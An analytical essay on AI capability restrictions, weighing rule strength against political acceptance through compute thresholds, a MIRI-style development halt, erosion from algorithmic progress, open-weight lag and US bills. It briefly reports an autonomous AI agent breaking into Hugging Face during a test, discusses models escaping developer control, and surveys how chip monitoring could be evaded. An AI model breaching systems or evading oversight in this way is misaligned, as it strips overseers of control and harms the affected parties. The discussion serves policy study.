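# The trade-off between strong and acceptable restrictions on AI capabilities

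## What capability restrictions are, and why strength and acceptance pull apart

A capability restriction is a rule that limits which AI abilities people build, who may use them, or who can get the resources to build them. Similar restrictions existed before AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention controls toxic chemicals and many of the ingredients for making them, and drone makers program "geofences" that make their drones hover at the edge of a forbidden zone. Both measures restrict an ability before anyone misuses it, whereas criminal law mostly punishes misuse afterward. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, cite these precedents and argue that some AI abilities deserve similar treatment.

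By late 2026, members of the United States Congress had proposed rules ranging from safety frameworks for the most advanced systems to mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Passing them has been much harder. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Those who would have to follow the rules tend to resist any that are strong enough to reduce the danger, and rules that everyone accepts may change little.

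An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer tunes by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so lawmakers often rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but these thresholds become less useful as better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Many developers keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

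The strength of a restriction is how much it would reduce the danger if a government adopted it, which depends on its scope, strictness, enforcement and durability. Its acceptability is how far the people and governments whose consent or compliance it needs will adopt it, obey it and leave it in force. Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that a restriction reaches, and leakage is the movement of that activity to people, firms or countries it doesn't cover.

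Restrictions can have surprising gaps in coverage. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might well not cover that breach. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

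### From disclosure to bans

The mildest restrictions only require developers to report information. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of frontier models report the models' dangerous capabilities. Such a rule does not change the model, so its value depends on what officials do with the information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats reporting as groundwork for every other measure, because officials who do not understand a technology will regulate the wrong things.

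Mandatory testing goes further, because a test can produce a result that somebody has to act on. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill of this kind circulated by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The threatened harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or losses above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

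Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. Lawyers call this kind of federal override preemption, or "floor" preemption when stricter state laws survive.

Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's permission to proceed. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy one, which resembles the approval a medicine needs before sale. They saw a case for development licences because models can be stolen before release and because companies use them internally before releasing them. They reserved licensing for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, and thought in 2023 that requiring it for existing systems might burden developers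 more than the risk justified.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would be a demanding restriction. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself to operate, with reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the proposal is still a framework, with no bill before the House, and does not define "AI company".

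Access limits restrict who can use a capability without removing it. A developer can check customers against lists of known offenders, filter requests and answers, or keep the model behind an API so that abusers can be cut off. Governments can restrict access to the inputs for AI, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of AI chips to China. A developer's limits depend heavily on who holds the model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

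A capability ceiling forbids or removes an ability in the AI system itself, such as carrying out long tasks without supervision or operating external tools like a web browser. A ceiling could also forbid recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors that then do the same. Bans go furthest and rule out a whole kind of system. Some would be narrow, such as a ban on applications like DeepNude, which removed people's clothes in photographs and which Anderljung and Hazell think the world would be better without. The proposed bans on superintelligence are much wider.

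This order is rough, because a licence granted to every applicant restricts less than a well-enforced limit on access.

### Who has to accept a rule

Companies can block a rule before it passes because they know more about the technology than the officials who would regulate it, and they can lobby and write bills of their own. If a rule passes anyway, they can arrange their business to stay under its thresholds. They have reason to resist almost any ceiling on capabilities, because no developer gains by making its own product worse, and one that does so alone loses ground to its competitors. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes this obstacle to an unusual ceiling, a deliberate limit on the accuracy of AI systems to protect the human production of knowledge. The paper leaves room for milder versions, such as rules within a single profession or usage warnings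 like those on medicines.

Researchers are more likely to evade restrictions. Some of them build or release open-weight models, and many can reproduce an ability that a rule withholds. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites. The next month a Stanford group spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues, who collected these cases, add that such imitations seem to fall short of the original, so the example is limited evidence that a withheld ability can be reproduced cheaply. Researchers also have a serious safety objection to restrictions. If fear of misuse keeps academics away from frontier models, fewer independent people can find the models' flaws.

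A country that doesn't sign an agreement can host the firms and projects that a stricter country drives away. Governments that do sign still have to trust each other to comply, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* cites weak cross-border verification as a reason to doubt that coordinated ceilings are feasible.

In a January 2022 poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey found 70% support. Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in one exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Public opinion like this can get a bill through a legislature, but it cannot make a foreign government sign a treaty or stop anyone from posting model weights online.

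Judging a proposal to ease the conflict therefore means asking how much protection it keeps and whether companies, researchers and other countries would each accept it. One family of proposals, called decomposed or modular regulation, divides AI systems, or the rules for them, into parts and restricts each part only as much as necessary.

### The Misuse-Use Trade-off

Much of the resistance to restrictions is reasonable, because a rule that stops harmful uses nearly always stops some good ones as well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Trade-off. It arises because many AI abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A question about how to break into a particular network may come from a thief or from the network's own security staff, and the company that runs the model usually cannot tell which.

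They split the trade-off into two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the uses. The Targetedness Ratio compares what a restriction does to misuse with what it does to use. Multiplied together, the two give the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost:

harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (harm of misuse ÷ value of use) × (share of misuse removed ÷ share of use removed)

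Above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value, leaving aside the cost of running it. (In prose the paper defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, with use on top. Its equation has misuse on top, and it calls a high ratio desirable, so the equation must be what they meant.)

In 2023, OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a filter against misuse had the same rates and blocked everything it flagged. Its Targetedness Ratio would be about 2.9 (26% divided by 9%). The filter would be worth having only where the harm of misuse was at least 35% of the value of use, which is a high threshold for a general-purpose assistant that millions of people use for ordinary work.

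Restrictions on capability tend to do badly on this trade-off because they act so early. Anderljung and Hazell use the term Misuse Chain for the steps that lead from an AI ability to harm. Someone acquires the ability and whatever else the misuse requires, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. They carry out the misuse, it causes harm, and other people respond. Society can intervene at any of these points, by modifying capabilities, by mitigating harm, or by punishing offenders and changing the rules. The later it intervenes, the more information it has. For example, an email filter can screen for fraud by examining the actual message and its sender, without determining whether a machine wrote the text.

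The paper therefore supports restricting capabilities only in some cases. The case for restriction is stronger when measures at later points in the chain do not work well enough, the potential harm is large, and it is possible to restrict the ability with little damage to legitimate use. The paper gives no threshold for any of these conditions.

In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a machine-learning program that proposes new molecules for medicines and normally penalises toxic ones. They reversed that preference by swapping a 1 and a 0, then ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the chemical warfare agent VX.

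The first two conditions clearly hold. A poisoner can strike almost anywhere and could kill many people before being punished. The third also holds, at least in theory. Developers could keep drug-discovery models behind an API, block any compound above a set level of toxicity, let scientists who work on countermeasures apply for approval, and log the outputs for the police. Most drug developers would barely notice these restrictions, since they are not looking for poisons. An image generator's filter, by contrast, may block an innocent prompt about the breast stroke but allow one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

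The toxin proposal is weak on coverage. MegaSyn's makers used public data and public software, so a determined person could train a substitute without using the API. Anderljung and Hazell concede this but argue that reducing the number of people able to cause harm still has some value. That seems right, though it falls short of prevention. They also expect controls outside AI to matter more in this case, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders.

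The framework has two gaps that bear on acceptance. It defines misuse as intentional, which leaves out accidents and systems that escape their developers' control, although the kill-switch bill and Anthropic's draft both cover them. It also adds up losses and benefits across society without accounting for how they are distributed. The lost uses fall on particular firms, laboratories and states, which know what they are losing and can fight to keep it, while the benefits are spread across people who will never learn that an attack would have reached them. A restriction can therefore score well above 1 and still have no supporter powerful enough to get it adopted.

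### Adoption as part of the calculation

One way to bring acceptance into the sum is to multiply three things:

expected effect = chance of adoption × coverage × risk reduction where obeyed

The hypothetical figures below compare a strict rule that would cut the risk by 80% among those who obey it with a mild rule that would cut it by 20%. Both rules have the same coverage in this example.

| Case | Chance of adoption | Coverage | Risk reduction where obeyed | Expected effect |
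|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Mild rule now | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.126 |
| Mild rule, if danger falls only above a critical strictness | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict rule after a wait that raises acceptance | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.216 |

In the first two rows, the mild rule comes out well ahead, although it does a quarter as much where it applies. This is the basic argument for moderation, and it depends on the mild rule's 0.70 chance of adoption. But mild rules can stall too. Saxena's count of stalled House bills, for example, includes an AI measure that would have required little more than transparency, incident reports and outside audits. If the mild rule's chance of adoption were only 0.40, the two rules would come out equal.

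The third row shows the first way the ranking can flip, which is when danger does not decline smoothly as rules tighten. If one unrestricted copy of a dangerous model is enough to do the damage, a rule that delays most copies but misses a few achieves almost nothing, however popular it is. The strict rule's 0.072 is then the better of two poor options. Whether a given danger behaves like this is a factual question. Weapons that a small group could build with a leaked model seem closer to this pattern, while bulk fraud seems closer to a smooth decline, since every fraud that a rule prevents means one fewer victim.

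Waiting can also reverse the ranking. If it would raise the strict rule's chance of adoption from 0.10 to 0.30, the rule's expected effect would triple to 0.216 and exceed the mild rule's. A chance of 0.175 would be enough to make the two equal. Acceptance can change. The kill-switch bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is unclear and that the states may move faster than Congress.

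But restrictions can also become less acceptable over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, restraint will cause greater visible losses, and investors who have paid for data centres in the expectation of continued progress will have more to lose. It acknowledges that lost jobs or criminal misuse could turn opinion back against AI. It also suggests reducing the losses from restraint by letting people keep using existing systems while a rule limits the development of new ones.

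Waiting for the strict rule also allows harm to occur in the meantime. If the mild rule could have been in force from the start, and the strict rule prevents only the harm that comes after the wait, then waiting is better only when less than about 42% of the total harm would occur during the wait. The table also favors the strict rule by giving both rules equal coverage, even though a heavier burden gives people more reason to leave. If leakage cut the strict rule's coverage from 0.9 to 0.5, its value with waiting would drop to 0.12, again below that of the mild rule. The illustration treats the two rules as alternatives, but a government might pass the mild one first, which could make the strict one easier or harder to pass later.

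### What experts thought in 2024

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) in effect asked experts about only the last term of the product. They approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 of them, a quarter, completed the survey. For each of 27 measures, respondents marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, then picked the ten measures that would work best together. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which made adoption certain.

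Even on that generous assumption, milder measures did best. Depending on the kind of risk, 70 to 91% agreed that incident reports and sharing security information would be effective, compared with 70 to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62 to 87% for outside audits. Majorities of 51 to 78% also backed a much stricter measure, "intolerable risk thresholds", which are red lines set by a third party that would force a developer to halt at once.

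The survey by Uuk and colleagues described capability restrictions as limits on risky abilities of deployed models, such as advanced autonomy or tool use. These restrictions were not among the eight priorities that the researchers drew up from the experts' ratings. In written comments, multiple experts agreed that the restrictions could be effective, particularly against chemical, biological and nuclear risks and disruption of critical infrastructure. Several doubted that they were feasible, citing economic incentives and the difficulty of isolating one ability from the rest. Others expected development to continue in secret, or skilled programmers to get around the limits.

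Those doubts deserve limited weight, because they come from free-text remarks and only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility. When respondents were formally asked whether the science was mature enough to implement each of the 27 measures robustly, at most 9% answered that it was not for any given measure. But one of the two obstacles the doubters raised, economic incentive, is a matter of consent rather than engineering, and respondents had been told to take consent for granted.

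Few respondents came from industry, the group whose consent was in question. Industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of respondents, while academics and non-profit staff made up about 80%. The answers are also old for this field. Uuk and colleagues ran the survey in August 2024, when the models in its scope probably included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Respondents assessed limits on autonomy and tool use nearly two years before an agent in one of OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face.

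## What makes a restriction effective, and how it erodes

Most proposals for strict rules limit computation ("compute") rather than capability itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from people, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. Computing operations are easy to count. Very few companies can make the chips.

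*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of the most advanced logic chips in 2023. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Five cloud companies held over two-thirds of the world's total by April 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

At first, a compute threshold avoids much of the conflict between strength and acceptance because it covers most frontier development and burdens only a few very large firms, but this advantage does not last.

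### What a count of training compute misses

A training threshold ignores inference, the running of a finished model. Developers can make a model more capable without extra training by letting it work longer on each problem. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A compute threshold also misses much of what a model learns from a stronger one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger teacher model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A rule that counts only the small model's own training leaves out the teacher's compute.

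A developer may never release the teacher model, and a rule that starts at release does not cover internal use. Starting the rule at training would cover it, provided the developer reports the training honestly. Ansari found no independent check on reported compute in the European Union's AI Act, in the American reporting order that the White House revoked in January 2025, or in Britain's voluntary scheme. And some dangerous models need little compute, like the toxin-designing program that ran on a 2015 MacBook.

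A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 shows that training compute now tracks capability only loosely. It pairs estimates of training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
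| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The EU automatically presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. GPT-4 is above this threshold, but Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that scores 22 points higher, is below it. Kimi K2.5 also matches Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute, though the compute figure for Grok 4 is little more than a guess.

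### A regime for halting development

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examines whether governments could still stop frontier development if they later wanted to. He starts from a treaty he and his colleagues drafted earlier. The numbers come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

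The regime's first rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The cap is low enough that two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, exceed it, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

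States would then find the world's AI chips and move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored data centres. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit fits the cap reasonably well, because an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24. States would also track chip production so that new chips went only to monitored sites.

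Inside those sites, monitors would have to tell training from inference and confirm that any training was permitted. Inspectors would do this in person at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices for the chips.

The regime would also limit research, because better algorithms would let someone build a dangerous model without breaking the cap. It would forbid work that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to train models across scattered machines, but would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover.

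States would verify one another's compliance, since none would keep to the restrictions for long if it suspected a rival of cheating. The United States and China would lead and bring in their allies.

The regime's main concession to win acceptance is to keep inference on existing models legal. Its drafters still acknowledge serious drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, the end of America's technological lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and new powers that a government could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

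### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make such a regime harder or impossible, and he rates how reversible each would be.

| Kind of failure | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
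| Erosion of the threshold | | Training across many small clusters; failure of research limits | Algorithmic progress; new methods and heavier use of inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of models that can run and spread on their own |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Everything in the last column is knowledge or software, which people can copy without limit, while three of the four reversible items are political. Waiting until a strict rule becomes popular is therefore risky. Governments may well change their minds, but by then the algorithms and models that defeat the rule could already be in circulation.

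These developments also make one another worse. A stock of untracked chips that is too small to train a dangerous model today could be enough once algorithms improve. Tracking is also becoming a larger task, because new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise the point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early, but he recommends measures well short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, funding monitoring technology and requiring developers to report capabilities.

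His argument depends most on the difference between training a model and using one. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Its weights are also easy to move. Those of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived. Governments would then have to police every small cluster able to run it.

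A model can therefore be dangerous before it is released. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help produce a catastrophic successor, even if it is never released. On this view, a restriction has to take effect before training, when officials know least about what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and Hazell are right that later interventions can draw on more information, but Barnett thinks they would mostly fail for this kind of model.

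The distinction between training a model and using it could become less clear. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute. Barnett accepts that inference, or running a trained model, might also lead to dangerous capabilities. But if that took a lot of inference, it might be possible only on large clusters that the regime already monitored.

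### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold becomes k times too high after this long:

months = 12 × log k ÷ log r

A threshold is "ten times too high" when developers need only a tenth of that compute to get the capability it was meant to block. The table applies the formula to the MIRI regime.

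| Fall in compute needed per year | Threshold ten times too high | 16-chip limit must shrink to one chip | Cap must fall from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 30 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 8 months | 13 months |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5 times by a separate method, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates of about 3 and 4 times.

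The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of capability was falling. The median was 16× per year. The estimate reaches 60× only when the levels are averaged using subjective weights, and the author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and got estimates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but described the method as quite unreliable.

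*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, also gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ten seems a sensible working figure, and 60 looks more like a bad case than a forecast. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold is badly out of date within a few years.

These rates all come from a period of nearly unrestricted development, and a worldwide cap might slow them. The newsletter piece attributes much of the measured progress to better data, including distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no new models above the cap to distill from.

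Other gains grow with the scale of training. In one experiment described in the same piece, the transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such methods scale-dependent. Someone with a small cluster would get less from them than the headline rate implies. The biggest advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to research described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and a cap would restrict that work as well.

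All this helps a rule that covers every developer, but a rule that covers only a few firms gets little of the benefit, because the others can keep scaling up and distilling. Average rates of progress can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

### Each correction reaches more people

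If the compute requirement fell tenfold each year, governments could try to keep the original protection by lowering the threshold at the same rate. After two years the MIRI cap would be 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring originally began. Projects that had needed only approval would now be illegal, and if the monitoring threshold fell by the same factor, to 10^20 FLOP, much smaller projects would need approval for the first time. Ansari cites Puri's warning that simply lowering thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

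They would also need to monitor smaller clusters. After one year, the 16 chips that had needed four years to reach a forbidden capability would need less than five months, and after 14 months even a single H100 would be over the limit. A rule that at first applied to owners of half-million-dollar clusters would then apply to anyone who had bought a chip for about $30,000. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. If these trends continued long enough, governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that they could, and think it would be wrong to try.

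The regime includes limits on research because they would slow the whole process. Barnett believes governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. The limits would affect far fewer people than a search for individual chips, but those people would lose the freedom to pursue and publish their work, and many of them object strongly.

So governments can choose, to some extent, whether the burden falls mainly on researchers or on chip owners. The more tightly they limit a small number of researchers, the fewer chip owners they would need to intrude on. Either way, they would lose some of the acceptance that a high threshold had at the start.

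### How long a rule for leading firms lasts

Governments could avoid most of this resistance by restricting only the leading firms. The White House's voluntary framework comes close to that. It reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but so far leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a rule protects people roughly until an open-weight model catches up, because anyone can then download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards.

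Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap in cyberattack skills may be slightly longer. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the better model, GLM-5.2, trailed by four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap for GLM-5.2's successor at six to seven months, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

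The true lag may be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

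A rule that covers only leading firms therefore provides a delay of roughly four to eight months, which is less time than most legislatures take to pass a law. AISI regards the delay as time for defenders to prepare. This is valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. But they have to be quick. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. The delay helps much less against a danger that nobody can patch, such as a new biological weapon.

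The more countries a pause covers, the longer outsiders take to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses based on the current gaps between developers, which might widen if those behind no longer had stronger models to learn from.

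### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics would abandon compute thresholds altogether. Ansari quotes Hooker's view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A fixed threshold can be too low and too high at once. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so the EU's threshold covers more models each year, and Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Yet Kimi K2.5 already falls below the current threshold. Raising it would exempt more such models, while lowering it would cover more harmless ones.

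Mueller's objection, also in Ansari's survey, is more basic. He argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over computing in general. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, frontier training will no longer need the large, visible data centres on which the case for governing compute depends.

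Defenders of thresholds mostly make more modest claims for them than critics suppose. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from controls on compute, review those controls periodically and use them only for risks that justify action in advance. Ansari expects that governments will have to keep adjusting thresholds and will eventually need capability tests too.

A crude threshold is acceptable when the rule is mild. If the threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a reporting rule makes the developer fill in some forms, while a ban stops the model from being built. The stricter the rule, the more harm these errors do and the more reason a developer has to fight the rule.

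Ansari offers a partial defence of strict rules, arguing that monitoring can be good enough even if it can be defeated. It has to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and leave evidence when a state cheats, which is roughly the standard nuclear inspectors work to. For now, the concentration of chips also makes monitoring easier. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that a major Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

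The technology is not ready, though. Ansari cites an estimate that monitoring devices built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 3 times a year, a threshold set today would be more than 400 times too high after five and a half years. The devices would also give the few states that produce advanced chips power over everyone else's computing, which importing countries would resist. Until such devices exist, a treaty would depend on inspectors with physical access to data centres, including military ones.

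## How company resistance shapes American frontier AI bills

Congress has never voted on anything like MIRI's regime. So far, only states have passed frontier AI laws, and these mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some began as much stricter bills. AI companies did much to weaken them, but so did governors, academics and the White House, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the companies.

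### What a company stands to lose

The simplest objection is the cost of complying, especially with fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he warned states could each define AI products differently. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He argued that small businesses would suffer most and that some would pull out of states where complying is difficult.

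CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly AI would spread, not on compliance costs.

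The cost argument is also weak against frontier rules because they cover a handful of rich companies, and a developer that can spend $100 million training a model can afford to write a safety plan.

Delay worries these companies more, at least when the law doesn't delay their rivals too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted the same kind of wait on its own, but for only 14 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). So the company would apparently accept a wait roughly four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. A less charitable reading is that the proposal is weak evidence of this, because it commits Anthropic to nothing unless it becomes law.

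A statute can also make a company easier to sue. It may set a standard of care that a plaintiff can accuse the company of failing to meet, and plaintiffs may use the risk reports it requires as evidence. Companies therefore have reason to ask that compliance count as a defence in court. Amodei publicly rejects that defence. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed every AI law.

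Companies also fear arbitrary enforcement. An official who can block a model can badly damage the company that made it, and might do so to punish the company for its politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models, but wanted to confine it to four risks and add protections against favouritism. The fear is reasonable, but it is also convenient for companies, because almost any protection against a hostile official also hinders a conscientious one.

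### What a company stands to gain, and the charge of capture

Companies sometimes ask for regulation. A single national rule would spare them from complying with different laws in each state, and a rule that binds everyone keeps careful companies from losing ground to less careful competitors. Critics suspect that companies also want to keep new competitors out. When an industry shapes the rules meant to control it for its own benefit, economists call it regulatory capture.

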